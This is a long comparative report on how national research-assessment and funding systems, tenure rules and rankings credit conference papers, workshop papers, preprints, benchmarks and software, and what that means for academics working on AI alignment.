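The CCF's 2022 list of recommended conferences omitted ICLR, which had first met nine years earlier. A department that followed the list strictly would have given a student no credit for an ICLR paper. By June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page of submission deadlines for CCF-recommended conferences, included ICLR with ICML and NeurIPS. The CCF seems to have added ICLR in a revision after 2022, but the page does not give the conference's grade.

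The government has tried to make universities rely less on counting publications. In 2020 the science ministry told institutions to judge researchers by a few representative works, and it classed papers presented at top international conferences as high-quality. That should suit alignment researchers, who could submit two or three strong conference papers and leave out the rest.

In March 2026, however, Chinese organisations threatened the standing of NeurIPS papers because the conference had published a policy on US sanctions that seemed to exclude many Chinese institutions. The CCF and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed umbrella body, stopped accepting applications for funding to travel to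 the conference. It also said it would not accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative works in applications for its own projects (Yicai Global, 2026).

NeurIPS apologised and corrected the policy, explaining that it had mistakenly linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the law required it to apply. It is unclear whether the association then lifted its ban. The association's projects are a small part of Chinese research funding, and the Shanghai page still listed NeurIPS as a recommended conference in June. But authors had to decide by early May whether to submit to NeurIPS, and cautious ones could have waited for ICLR's September deadline.

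### Italy and Spain

Italy judges papers, while Spain judges people. Experts in both countries have used conference ratings to help them with computing.

Each university submits a selection of recent outputs to Italy's national evaluation, the VQR. Panels grade them by peer review, using citation data to help in the sciences. A conference's rating can inform a panellist's judgement without determining the grade, so a NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR paper starts with an advantage but can still get a low grade.

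Good grades bring money in two ways. First, up to 30 per cent of the universities' main state grant is a performance premium, and the ministry divides at least three fifths of that premium, almost a fifth of the grant, according to VQR results. Second, the results determine which departments can compete to become "departments of excellence". The 180 winners share about €271 million a year for five years, roughly €1.5 million a year each, and can spend much of it on hiring. A computing department can therefore benefit directly from its staff's best papers, whereas in Finland the money goes to the university, which may keep it.

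In Spain, an individual academic asks the national quality agency, ANECA, to recognise a six-year period of research, known as a *sexenio*. The applicant submits five contributions, and a committee from the field decides whether to recognise the period. The computing committee has accepted papers from highly rated conferences as well as journal articles. Five papers in six years is a modest number in machine learning, so a researcher in that field could have much more time left for workshop papers or safety tests than a philosopher who writes slowly.

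A pass permanently raises the academic's salary and helps with promotion. It has also determined teaching load. From 2012, a government decree set the normal load at 24 credits a year. Academics with a strong enough series of passes taught 16, and universities could assign up to 32 to those without a recent pass. None of the other countries' schemes links assessment to an individual's research time so directly.

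A 2023 university law replaced these bands with a range of 120 to 240 teaching hours a year. Universities now choose where each person falls in that range and can still take *sexenios* into account. ANECA now asks applicants to explain the importance of each of their five contributions in a short narrative, and a high venue rating is only one kind of evidence they can use.

### Tenure and CSRankings in the United States

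No national body grades academics in the United States, but an individual can lose more there than under most national schemes. An assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The department asks senior academics elsewhere for letters about the candidate's work, votes, and sends a recommendation to the university's leaders. A candidate who is denied tenure normally has to leave the university.

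Under the Computing Research Association's standards, a tenure candidate in alignment loses nothing by publishing at NeurIPS rather than in a journal. In a 2015 memo for the association, Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider advised committees to concentrate on a candidate's best one or two papers when hiring and best three to five when deciding on promotion. They hoped this would discourage people from dividing their results into many small papers. The association cannot make departments follow this advice, but in a department that did, an alignment researcher would be free to try risky projects and present unfinished ideas at workshops, provided a few papers turned out very well.

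The letters may be a bigger problem for a young subject. Few tenured professors specialise in alignment, so a department may have to request them from people in neighbouring fields, who are likely to know NeurIPS better than they know the questions the candidate works on.

Departments also compete with one another, and CSRankings gives them a public score. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, created the site, which counts papers at a few selective conferences in each area of computing. For machine learning, these are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each paper is worth one point, split equally among its authors, so a department with one of four authors gets a quarter of a point. Workshop papers, preprints and papers at AIES or FAccT earn nothing.

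CSRankings then combines the areas with a geometric mean. If a department has p₁ points in the first area, p₂ in the second, and so on for n areas, its score is:

[(p₁ + 1) × (p₂ + 1) × … × (pₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

This formula rewards breadth. Suppose a department has 19 points in machine learning and none in robotics, in a ranking of 27 areas. One more point in machine learning multiplies the product by 21/20 and raises the score by about 0.2 per cent. A first point in robotics doubles the product and raises the score by 2.6 per cent. Alignment papers at NeurIPS count as machine learning, where large departments already have many points. A department head who cared only about the ranking would therefore rather hire a roboticist than an alignment researcher. Computer vision has the same disadvantage in departments that are already strong in it.

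CSRankings credits a researcher's earlier papers to their current department, so a university that hires someone from an AI company immediately gains all their NeurIPS papers. Under REF 2029, a British university making the same hire usually gains none of them.

It is hard to judge how far this affects hiring. Department heads know their rank and doctoral applicants look it up, so departments have a motive to improve it. But no rule requires a tenure committee to consider CSRankings, and a single appointment changes a large department's score only slightly.

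### What replaces venue ratings in the Netherlands

Dutch universities have moved further away from venue ratings than most. Under their Strategy Evaluation Protocol for 2021–2027, an outside committee assesses each research unit every six years. The unit first describes its aims and strategy, supporting its account with case studies and indicators it selects. The committee then judges the quality of the research, its relevance to society, and the unit's prospects in light of those aims. It gives a written verdict without marks, and no national funding depends on the outcome.

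This suits some kinds of alignment work that score badly elsewhere. A group could present a preprint that changed how companies train their models, or a safety test that a government agency uses, and argue that it had achieved what it set out to do. It could also present its NeurIPS papers as evidence of quality, which would probably impress a committee of computer scientists.

Many other European institutions have promised to move in the same direction. They signed the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, which dates from 2022, and most belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which oversees it. Signatories commit themselves to four main changes:

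- They will recognise more kinds of contribution, such as data and software.
- They will rely mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at its centre.
- They will abandon inappropriate uses of metrics based on journals and publications, such as the impact factor and the h-index.
- They will avoid using rankings of research organisations to assess researchers.

A university that gave every ICORE A* paper the same credit without reading it would be taking the kind of shortcut that CoARA signatories promised to give up, although the commitments do not mention conference grades. Each signatory writes its own action plan, and CoARA cannot punish signatories that do nothing, so a signature is weak evidence of how a department hires.

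Qualitative judgement also takes more time, and a hiring committee without an alignment expert may judge papers by their venues instead, as British departments are tempted to do. The reform probably helps alignment researchers most in departments that already have several people in the field.

### Ten countries compared

The entries for China and the United States describe common practice, since universities there set their own rules.

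| Country | Subject of the assessment | Does money follow? | How a main-conference paper fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Universities, through points for every paper | Yes, 14 per cent of core funding | NeurIPS and ICML at level 3 and ICLR at level 1 for papers up to 2026; level 2 proposed for ICLR from 2027 |
| Norway | Universities, institutes and hospitals, through points for every paper | For institutes and hospitals, but no longer for universities | Takes the level of its proceedings' series or publisher |
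| United Kingdom | Departments, through selected outputs | Yes | A panel grades the paper itself; the venue has no official weight |
| Australia | Nobody, until a new national system starts | No | All three are A* in ICORE, which departments may choose to use |
| Poland | Each discipline at each university | Yes, and the right to award doctorates | 200 points, the maximum, for an A* conference |
| China | Individual academics and students, under university rules | Depends on the university | NeurIPS and ICML have an A from the CCF; ICLR joined the list later |
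| Italy | Selected outputs, with results for universities and departments | Yes, to both | Peer review decides, and a high rating helps |
| Spain | Individual academics | Yes, as higher salary | Can serve as one of the five contributions |
| United States | Individual academics, at hiring and tenure | No national money | On a par with a journal article; all three count in CSRankings |
| Netherlands | Research units | No | Has no fixed value, but the unit can cite it as evidence |

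## Workshop papers, competition entries and preprints

A main-conference paper earns some credit in most of the countries compared above, but alignment work that appears only at a workshop, in a competition or on a preprint server often earns none. In Finland and Norway, credit depends largely on whether the work has an ISSN or ISBN. In Britain, any research output can earn credit if a university submits it and a panel rates it highly enough.

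Australia has no national assessment in operation, so it gives this work no direct credit, and how much a workshop paper helps an academic there depends on the department.

### What each kind of work earns

*Ignore Previous Prompt*, the 2022 paper on making a language model disobey its developer, appeared at a non-archival NeurIPS workshop. A Finnish university could not report such a paper as a peer-reviewed conference paper, because the Publication Forum requires those to have an ISSN or ISBN. It also could not claim the 0.1 points that the ministry awards for an unreviewed conference paper, because that category is for papers in proceedings, which a non-archival workshop does not publish. In Norway, Sikt excludes papers that circulate only at the conference, including this one.

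A British university could submit the paper. REF 2021's *Annex C* counted both papers in proceedings and "other conference contributions which meet the definition of research" as conference contributions. The guidance from REF 2029 (2025) still defines research as an investigation that leads to new insights, which the researchers share effectively. A short paper demonstrating a new attack on language models should easily meet that definition, though it might not get a high grade.

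The same paper would earn much more credit in the two Nordic countries if it appeared in published proceedings. In Finland, a reviewed and openly available paper in a level 1 series earns 1.2 points, or about €4,549. In Norway, it earns one point in a level 1 series and 0.7 in a book, before the credit is divided among the authors' institutions. Sikt also requires reviewers to have assessed the whole paper. A workshop that chose its speakers from abstracts and printed their full papers afterwards would not meet this requirement, even if the series was on the register.

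Publication in proceedings does not formally affect a paper's grade in the British system. However, the REF 2029 open-access policy (2024) covers conference papers in proceedings with an ISSN, even if the proceedings had no peer review. Authors must publish openly or deposit a copy, normally within three months. PMLR and CEUR, the two series that machine-learning workshops use most, are free to read online, so the requirement should rarely cause trouble.

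A competition win is harder to credit. Neither Nordic scheme has a category for entries such as the trigger phrases teams submitted to the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, so any credit must come from a report on the entry. Finland gives a published research report 0.1 points, worth about €379, regardless of the team's ranking. Norway normally excludes working reports and memos. A British university could submit the report, the code, or both as a single output. The panel would then have to decide what the team had discovered, which might be little if it won mainly by using more computing power.

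Finland and Norway give no credit for preprints unless a reviewed version follows. But Finland gives 0.1 points for a newspaper article, so a researcher who posted an alignment result only as a preprint and then explained it in a newspaper would earn credit for the article and not for the preprint.

In Britain, the output categories for REF 2021 included working papers, whether shared as preprints or self-published. The University of Cambridge's guidance for an earlier round also listed working papers on preprint servers as eligible. The category seems broad enough to include original research posted on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. A department that submitted such a post would still risk the panel reacting badly.

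| Work | Finland | Norway | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-archival workshop paper | Nothing, since it has no ISSN or ISBN | Nothing, for the same reason | Eligible as a conference contribution | Nothing; no assessment and no ICORE grade |
| Workshop paper in reviewed proceedings | 1.2 points if open and at level 1 | 1 point in a level 1 series, 0.7 in a level 1 book | Eligible; open-access rule applies if there is an ISSN | Nothing; ICORE grades only main-track papers |
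| Winning competition entry with a short report | 0.1 points for a published report | Nothing, since working reports do not count | Eligible if it contains new insights | Nothing |
| Preprint or forum post | Nothing for a preprint; no clear category for a post | Nothing, since review must come first | Eligible as a working paper | Nothing |

British departments make little use of this freedom. According to McKenna's *ARMA REF Forum Keynote Presentation Slides* (2026), software, datasets and other outputs outside the usual forms made up 2.4 per cent of the 185,594 outputs in REF 2021, or about 4,450. Journal papers made up 82 per cent, up from 62 per cent in the 1996 assessment. These figures cover every subject, and computing may differ. Still, a lecturer who hopes to build a REF record on preprints will probably have to persuade a cautious head of department.

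### Datasets, benchmarks and software

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, usually with software for scoring the answers. It can be among the most useful things an alignment researcher produces, because other people can run it on each new model. Finland's tables of coefficients have no entry for datasets or software, and Norway accepts only books, chapters and articles.

Norway makes one exception, for peer-reviewed anthropological films, which count as articles if they appear in an approved journal. So far, one such journal publishes them. The National Board of Scholarly Publishing could presumably make the same exception for datasets if a journal reviewed them, but it has not done so, and a safety benchmark therefore earns no points on its own.

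REF 2029 lists software, code and datasets as outputs that can be submitted in their own right. Its definition of research includes developing new analytical techniques but excludes routine testing. An academic who designed a new test for deception in language models could therefore submit it, but one who ran an existing test on the latest model and reported the score might have nothing eligible, even if regulators wanted the result.

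Poland's points system and CSRankings give credit based on publication venue, so a dataset without a paper earns none. Dutch research units can present such a dataset as evidence in their own evaluations.

### Why workshops stay non-archival

NeurIPS holds its workshops in December and ICML's deadline is in January, so an author can present unfinished work at a workshop, get feedback, and submit a better version to ICML a few weeks later. If the workshop published proceedings, ICML would reject a paper that substantially repeated the workshop paper. Authors would then keep their best work away from the workshop, so organisers who want good submissions have a strong reason to stay non-archival.

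The financial case for this in Finland is weaker than it looks. ICML accepts about 27 per cent of submissions, and an open-access ICML paper from 2026 earns 4.8 points, so one attempt with an average submission is worth about 1.3 points. An archival workshop paper at level 1 earns 1.2. When ICML moves to level 2 in 2027, the expected value of one attempt will drop to about one point if the ministry keeps its present weights. A second attempt at another conference with similar odds and the same level would raise it to about 1.7. From 2027, a Finnish author who expected to give up after one rejection would therefore earn the university more points from the archival workshop, but would have a less impressive CV.

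In Finland and Norway, authors who never expand a workshop paper into a full paper receive no credit for the research, even though it passed the workshop's review. Their project may have produced a negative result, or they may lack the time and computing power for the extra experiments that conference reviewers want.

Some NeurIPS workshops used to offer formal publication. dblp lists separate volumes of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR)* for more than ten of them between 2021 and 2023. One workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", published volumes in all three years on ideas that had failed to work as hoped, and in 2023 it concentrated on the failures of large models. It would have suited a paper on an alignment method that didn't work. Under the NeurIPS guidance for 2026, every workshop paper is non-archival, which seems to have closed this option.

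### Two workshops that gained a level

The organisers of the Northern Lights Deep Learning Workshop in Tromsø, Norway, announced on 30 October 2020 that the Norwegian register had accepted their proceedings at level 1, and told authors that their contributions would now count. By January 2024 the workshop had become a conference, and its proceedings appeared in PMLR.

Organisers of a meeting in Norway have a reason to seek Norwegian approval, since local authors benefit. An alignment workshop in San Diego or Vienna might have one Norwegian author or none. Its organisers would have to set up proceedings to earn that author a point, and everyone else would lose the chance to send the same paper to ICML.

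The Finnish case concerns the workshops at PerCom, a conference on pervasive computing (computers built into everyday surroundings). The main conference was at level 2, but its workshops were listed separately at level 0. Someone asked the Publication Forum to raise the workshops to level 1, pointing out that each paper had more than two reviews, that over half of submissions were rejected, and that the papers appeared in the proceedings of IEEE, a large engineering society.

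The proposer also suggested deleting the workshops' entry. Their papers would then have received level 1 through their publisher, IEEE, which was higher than the workshops' own rating.

The computing panel considered the request in May 2026 but did not need to act, because the workshops had already moved up to level 1 in 2024. That move raised the credit for each open-access paper from 0.12 to 1.2 points, so in 2025 a PerCom workshop paper earned as many points as an ICLR paper.

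### When a full paper repeats a workshop paper

A British department has little reason to submit both versions of a project to the REF, since shared material earns credit only once. If the two papers are too similar, REF assessors count them as one output and mark one unclassified, wasting a place that a different paper could have filled.

Before REF 2021, some academics worried that an early workshop paper would count against a later journal article if the project spanned two assessment periods. In REF 2021's *Clarification Regarding Pre-published Outputs*, the computing panel said it would treat earlier conference and workshop papers as "pre-published", much like preprints. The fuller paper remained eligible as long as the earlier one had not been submitted to REF 2014, and the panel would ignore the overlap when grading it.

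This was generous to computer scientists, who might otherwise have avoided workshops near the end of a period. If the REF 2029 panel takes the same view, departments will need to be careful in late 2028. Suppose a group has a workshop paper due in December 2028 and expects to publish the full version at ICML in July 2029. The university could submit the workshop paper to REF 2029, but might then be unable to claim the full paper in the following exercise. It would do better to wait unless it was short of good outputs.

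### Routes to formal publication

Researchers usually turn uncredited work into credited work by expanding it and submitting it to a main conference. Sikt requires a reported conference paper to be original and previously unpublished, but it evidently does not count a preprint as prior publication, since otherwise very few machine-learning papers would qualify. The author gets credit only for the final version.

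NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmarks and datasets, now called the Evaluations & Datasets Track. Its papers appear in the conference proceedings, so a Finnish university should be able to claim the full NeurIPS rate for them. A safety benchmark released only as a download earns the university nothing, but an accepted paper describing it could bring in about €18,000.

Competition reports have had a less reliable route to publication. dblp lists PMLR volumes for the NeurIPS competitions of 2021 and 2022, and a separate one for a 2022 contest on finding cells in microscope images. Its list up to mid-2025 has no such volume for 2023, the year of the Trojan Detection Challenge. A winning team from that year would have had to write a full paper and publish it elsewhere.

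Some alignment papers make an argument rather than report an experiment. ICML opened a track for such position papers in 2024 and published the accepted ones in its proceedings. The track became more useful in late 2025, when arXiv began to require peer review for position papers and review articles before accepting them (Avasthi, 2026). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a research agenda in 2016, might have had to pass peer review before arXiv accepted it under this rule.

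*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. Its reviewers mainly ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, rather than whether the result is important. This helps authors whose work is sound but too modest for ICML. The journal also awards certificates for good surveys and for reproductions of earlier work. TMLR's *Accepted papers* list includes a September 2026 reproduction of a study in mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers.

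A TMLR paper can also be presented at a conference. NeurIPS (2026) announced a journal track with 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR. One of the 64, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scores AI developers on how much they disclose and first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The track allows this governance research to be presented at a conference ranked A*, whereas AIES is ranked only C. The paper is still a TMLR article, so a formula would apply the journal's level and not the conference's.

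Programmers can write a short article about their software for a journal that reviews the code. *FairSense-AgentiX* (Narayanan, Sekhon and colleagues, 2026) is such an article, about a program for analysing bias and other risks in AI. It was submitted to the *Journal of Open Source Software* in May 2026 and published in October after two people had reviewed it. In Finland or Norway, the article could earn points if the journal were rated level 1, but the program itself could not.

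All these routes require a researcher to write the paper, answer reviewers and sometimes run more experiments, even though the people who need the result may already have read the preprint. A safety test can go out of date as soon as a new model appears, so several months of extra work on the paper may be hard to justify except as a way to get credit.

### arXiv's limits on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to 闻乐 (2026). Moderators complained of thin papers and of "salami"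 papers, in which authors split one study across several papers.

Rejected submissions count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three active submissions at once. But the limit applies only to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having co-authors take turns submitting.

The cap of two papers a month allows 24 a year, far more than most academics write, so it should have little effect on alignment research. It could briefly delay a student who finished three papers for the same NeurIPS deadline and had no co-author free to submit the third. It is harder on independent researchers who work alone, especially if moderators reject their papers. The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep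 rising despite author cap* (2026).

Other restrictions could matter more. Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), lists tests of AI models and theories about the future of AI among the excluded subjects. These cover a good deal of AI safety. SocArXiv still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

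### Whether unreviewed work should earn credit

A funding formula that paid for preprints would be easy to exploit. If Finland paid for a preprint as it pays for an open level 1 article, an academic who posted two a month would earn 28.8 points a year, worth about €109,000. The total is fixed, so this money would come from universities whose staff wrote fewer and better papers. AI tools now make it easy to produce that many plausible papers, and arXiv's moderators cannot be expected to stop it. A researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) noted that arXiv's mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

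In Norway, Sikt explains that the definition of a scientific publication exists to measure output for budgets, should not be too wide, and does not determine what science is or should be. On this view, a formula can leave out an excellent preprint without implying that it is bad. Problems arise when a promotion committee uses the same definition to judge a person, since the committee could read the preprint instead.

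Avasthi argues against adding more gatekeeping to preprints. Under arXiv's cap, the amount of science that enters the record depends on volunteer moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi also objects to treating fast, AI-assisted work as suspect, because people still choose the questions and judge the results. The argument, which is about access to arXiv, would be weaker if applied to funding, because a ministry with a fixed budget has to leave some work unfunded, while an archive can hold any number of papers.

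Withholding credit is harder to defend where experts read the work anyway. A REF panel can give a worthless preprint the lowest grade, and a department gains nothing by flooding the panel because it may submit only a fixed number of outputs. The difficulty in Britain is mostly that universities lack confidence in how unusual outputs will be judged. Derrick, Hettrick and colleagues wrote a white paper for the Hidden REF, an exercise that celebrates research contributions the REF tends to overlook. They proposed using it to test ways of judging such outputs, and expected universities to submit more of them to the REF once they trusted the judging. The 2.4 per cent share in REF 2021 suggests considerable distrust.

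A formula could also credit preprints after they have been reviewed. F1000Research already publishes articles before inviting reviews, and REF 2029 treats it as automatically meeting the open-access policy. Norway requires review before publication, which seems to rule this out. Machine learning would be a convenient field in which to try it, because ICLR already keeps its reviews online, including those of rejected papers. Someone would still have to decide how good a rejected paper's reviews must be for it to earn a point.

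## Studies of whether assessment rules change what academics publish

Extra credit for preprints or workshop papers would help alignment only if academics respond to such incentives. They could respond by publishing more papers, by sending the same work to different venues, or by changing their research topic. Researchers have studied the first two responses for more than twenty years, with mixed results. Only a change of topic would affect how many researchers work on alignment, and there is much less evidence on that response.

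### Whether payment produces more papers

In the mid-1990s the Australian government began dividing some university funding by a formula that included a raw count of publications, so a paper in a weak journal earned as much as one in a strong journal. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* puts the value of each new paper at $761 to $1,061 between 1995 and 2000.

Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* found that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, had risen by 25 per cent in a decade. Over part of the same period, the country's citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed the funding formula, because most of the extra papers were in lower-impact journals, where acceptance may be easier. Her *Modifying publication practices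 in response to funding formulas* showed that the incentive could reach academics because many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, that had earned it.

Research policy specialists cited this as a warning for over a decade. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) then repeated the analysis with a longer run of data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded that Butler was wrong. By their figures, both the quantity and quality of Australian research improved after the reform. Butler disputed their assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be low-quality.

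The dates are also a problem for Butler's argument. Accounts differ on whether the reform began in 1993 or 1995, but Australia had already dropped to tenth place by 1993. Even if the reform began in 1993, the formula had no time to change what academics wrote, let alone how often others cited it.

Norway's indicator gave level 2 articles extra points, partly to avoid encouraging many weak papers. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014), by a Danish team including Aagaard and Bloch, provides the main evidence on its effects. It combines publication and citation data with interviews and two surveys. One survey went to nearly 10,000 researchers, and about a third replied.

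Norway's publication points rose by 82 per cent between 2004 and 2012. The number of Norwegian papers in the Web of Science database rose by 69 per cent, which is probably the more reliable figure because it does not depend on how thoroughly universities reported their work. The citation impact of Norwegian papers stayed about the same, and the evaluators found no sign that researchers were splitting their results into smaller papers.

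The growth in Web of Science papers had started before the indicator, and Norway was also spending much more on research. The evaluators thought the indicator had probably contributed anyway, because points grew considerably faster than resources. The financial reward for points looks like a weak explanation, because the value of each point fell substantially over the period while output kept rising at a steady rate.

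Most of the increase came from people who had published little before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about a fifth. Those who published averaged 20 per cent more level 1 publications but only 10 per cent more at level 2, despite its higher reward. An alignment researcher in a computing department probably resembles the academics whom the indicator affected least, since publishing was already expected in their field.

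Three of the evaluators later compared the two countries in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016). They argued that Norway's model, which took account of quality, had worked better than Australia's. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017) replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the article's own evidence contradicted this conclusion. If they are right about both countries, Australia did not have the decline that Norway's levels were supposed to have prevented.

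Finland did not follow the Norwegian pattern. *Julkaisupaine suomalaisessa tiedeyhteisössä*, a study of national staff and publication records, found that average output per member of university staff did not rise between 1998 and 2016, even though publications entered Finland's funding model in 2007. Publications counted for very little in the formula until 2015, so the incentive was weak for most of this period.

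### What happened when Norway stopped paying

If paying universities for publications had kept Norwegian output up, output should fall now that the payments have ended. HK-dir reported the change in September 2024, so 2025 was the first full year in which academics knew that their publications would earn their university nothing.

The University of Bergen's publications fell by 1.6 per cent that year and its points by 3 per cent, according to preliminary figures in its *Vitenskapelig publisering ved UiB 2025* (2026). But the falls had been slightly larger the year before, at 3 and 4 per cent (*Vitenskapelige publikasjoner ved UiB*, 2025), and the decline began in 2021.

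Bergen also had fewer academic staff in 2025. Points per full-time academic rose from 1.38 to 1.40 but remained below the 2021 figure of 1.61. The university attributes the decline since 2021 mainly to a drop in its share of the authors on each paper, which reduces its points even when the number of papers stays much the same.

There is no clear sign that academics lost interest in better-rated venues. The share of Bergen's output at level 2 fell from 29 to 27 per cent, which is within its usual range. In the faculty of science and technology, which is closest to machine learning, the share has been 34 per cent for four years.

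These figures cover one university, and many papers from 2025 must have been under way before the announcement. Norway also replaced its national publication database in October 2025, so some of the change could reflect how people register their work. Even so, a larger change would be expected if publishing collapsed without the money.

### Whether authors choose better-rated venues

In 2015 and 2016, a reviewed article earned a Finnish university 1 point at level 0, 1.5 at level 1 and 3 at level 2 or 3. Level 1 publications increased by about half between 2012 and 2016, from 10,307 to 15,725, while level 0 publications fell by about a third. In 2015 and 2016, level 3 publications fell by 15 to 20 per cent and level 2 publications fell slightly.

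Authors seem to have moved to the middle of the scale rather than the top. This makes sense if they considered their chances of acceptance. An author can resubmit a rejected paper to a level 1 journal but loses several months, and level 2 was worth only twice as much as level 1. Moving from level 0 to level 1 brought a smaller gain but was far easier.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with authors. The Publication Forum's panels rate new journals every year, so an academic's articles could have moved from level 0 to level 1 even if the academic kept publishing in the same journal. Finnish researchers were also collaborating more with foreign colleagues, which would have pushed them towards international journals under any formula.

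The Polish evidence covers 452,277 publications that universities submitted to the national evaluation for 2009 to 2016. Articles in journals with an impact factor became more common, without a fall in quality on a citation-based measure. However, academics responded only to incentives that were clear and stable. Poland's new points for conferences may therefore have little effect until academics believe that the minister will not change them.

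Australia's graded list of journals didn't last long enough to provide much evidence of its effect on publishing. *An evaluation of the Australian Research Council's journal ranking* (2010) reports that the final list, which appeared early that year, seemed to have increased publication in A* journals. But the evaluation dates from September 2010, so academics must have submitted many of the papers it counted before they saw the final list. They could have been reacting to earlier drafts, which had circulated since 2006.

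*The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) reports that Marques and colleagues linked Britain's REF and its predecessor to a decline in conference papers and every other type of publication except journal articles. They studied education departments, where journal articles usually carry more prestige than conference papers. The opposite is often true in computing, so the same pressure to submit one's best work could favour conference papers there.

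### Chinese computer scientists and the CCF list

The most relevant study of venue ratings is *The impact of conference ranking systems in computer science* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2018). It examined whether Chinese authors had moved towards conferences on the China Computer Federation's list. It compared where authors from China, Australia, Germany, India and the United States had published, using about 728,000 papers from 521 conferences between 2005 and 2016.

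Li and colleagues used a regression to hold constant each conference's size, citations, location, subfield, and the standing of its authors, because A-rated conferences are also larger and better known, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The table shows how many Chinese papers a listed conference attracted for every one at an otherwise similar unlisted conference.

| CCF grade | 2010–2012 | 2014–2016 |
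|---|---|---|
| C | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| A | 2.5 | 4.4 |

In the earlier period, Chinese authors favoured all the listed conferences about equally. In the later period they clearly distinguished between the grades, while authors in the other four countries showed no such change. Australia's CORE grades had seemed to influence Chinese authors before 2013, but that effect disappeared once China had its own list. Among conferences with the same grade, highly cited ones attracted fewer Chinese papers than others, so Chinese authors were not simply choosing conferences by their citations.

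China's share of the papers at listed conferences had already doubled between 2005 and 2011, so most of that rise can't be due to the list. Li and colleagues date the list to the end of 2010 in one place and to 2012 in another. If the first date is right, their "before" period includes two years in which authors could already consult the list, and the true effect may be larger than it appears in the table.

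India is a useful comparison because its computer science was also growing quickly. Its share of papers roughly tripled between 2005 and 2015 at both listed and unlisted conferences. China's share tripled at listed conferences but fell by about a third at unlisted ones. This contrast, together with the pattern across the grades, makes it quite likely that the list had some effect, although researchers who were becoming more ambitious might have dropped weaker conferences without it.

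The evidence that CORE changed Australian behaviour is weaker. Before 2013, an A* conference attracted about twice as many Australian papers as a similar unranked one, but it also attracted about 1.7 times as many German papers, and German researchers had no stake in the ranking. The A* conferences may simply have been good enough to attract researchers from everywhere. After 2013, most CORE grades were associated with fewer Australian papers.

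### Hungarian researchers who left

In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) argue that Hungary's research evaluation, which has traditionally favoured journals, drives computer scientists who publish at conferences out of the country. They traced 442 researchers who had published at conferences and scored each one, counting a paper at an A* conference as one point and a paper at an A conference as a third of a point.

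Of the 56 researchers who scored 12 or more, 43 now work abroad and 12 are still in Hungarian research. Of the 228 with the lowest scores (1 to 3), 49 are abroad. Tapolcai and colleagues say young researchers face a choice, because Hungarian doctorates and grants depend on journal papers while international careers in computing depend on top conferences.

The figures don't show that the rules made people leave. A researcher who moves to a strong foreign group will probably publish more at top conferences, and the scores appear to include work from after the move. Foreign universities also pay more and have more computing power. A good test of the explanation would be a comparison with a neighbouring country that has similar salaries but whose assessment system credits conferences.

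Tapolcai and colleagues report that Hungary keeps a larger share of its theoretical researchers than of its applied researchers in the middle of the scale, and suggest that this is because evaluators have had longer to get used to theory conferences. Among researchers who scored between 6 and 12, 68 per cent of theorists and 22 per cent of applied researchers remain in Hungarian research. But between 3 and 6 the figure is 55 per cent for both groups, and above 12 the applied researchers are slightly more likely to have stayed. It is hard to see why the rules would affect only one of these three bands.

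Hungary may soon provide better evidence. In 2026 the state's contract with HUN-REN, its network of research institutes, began to count papers from A and A* conferences. Tapolcai and colleagues want the whole country to treat A* conference papers as equal to papers in the top tenth of journals.

### Finland's downgrade of 271 journals

In December 2024 the Publication Forum's steering group decided that 271 journals from the open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers would drop to level 0 at the start of 2025. Publication Forum's *Changes to the classification* (2024) says that 16 other MDPI journals and 22 from Frontiers stayed at level 1 at the panels' request. After the downgrade, an article in one of the 271 journals earned its university a tenth of what it had before.

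Publication Forum's *Grey area journals to level 0* calls the downgraded titles "grey area" journals, which it defines as journals that charge authors a fee and try to publish as many papers as possible while spending the least time on editing and quality checks. The number of Finnish articles in MDPI journals had grown more than tenfold between 2016 and 2021.

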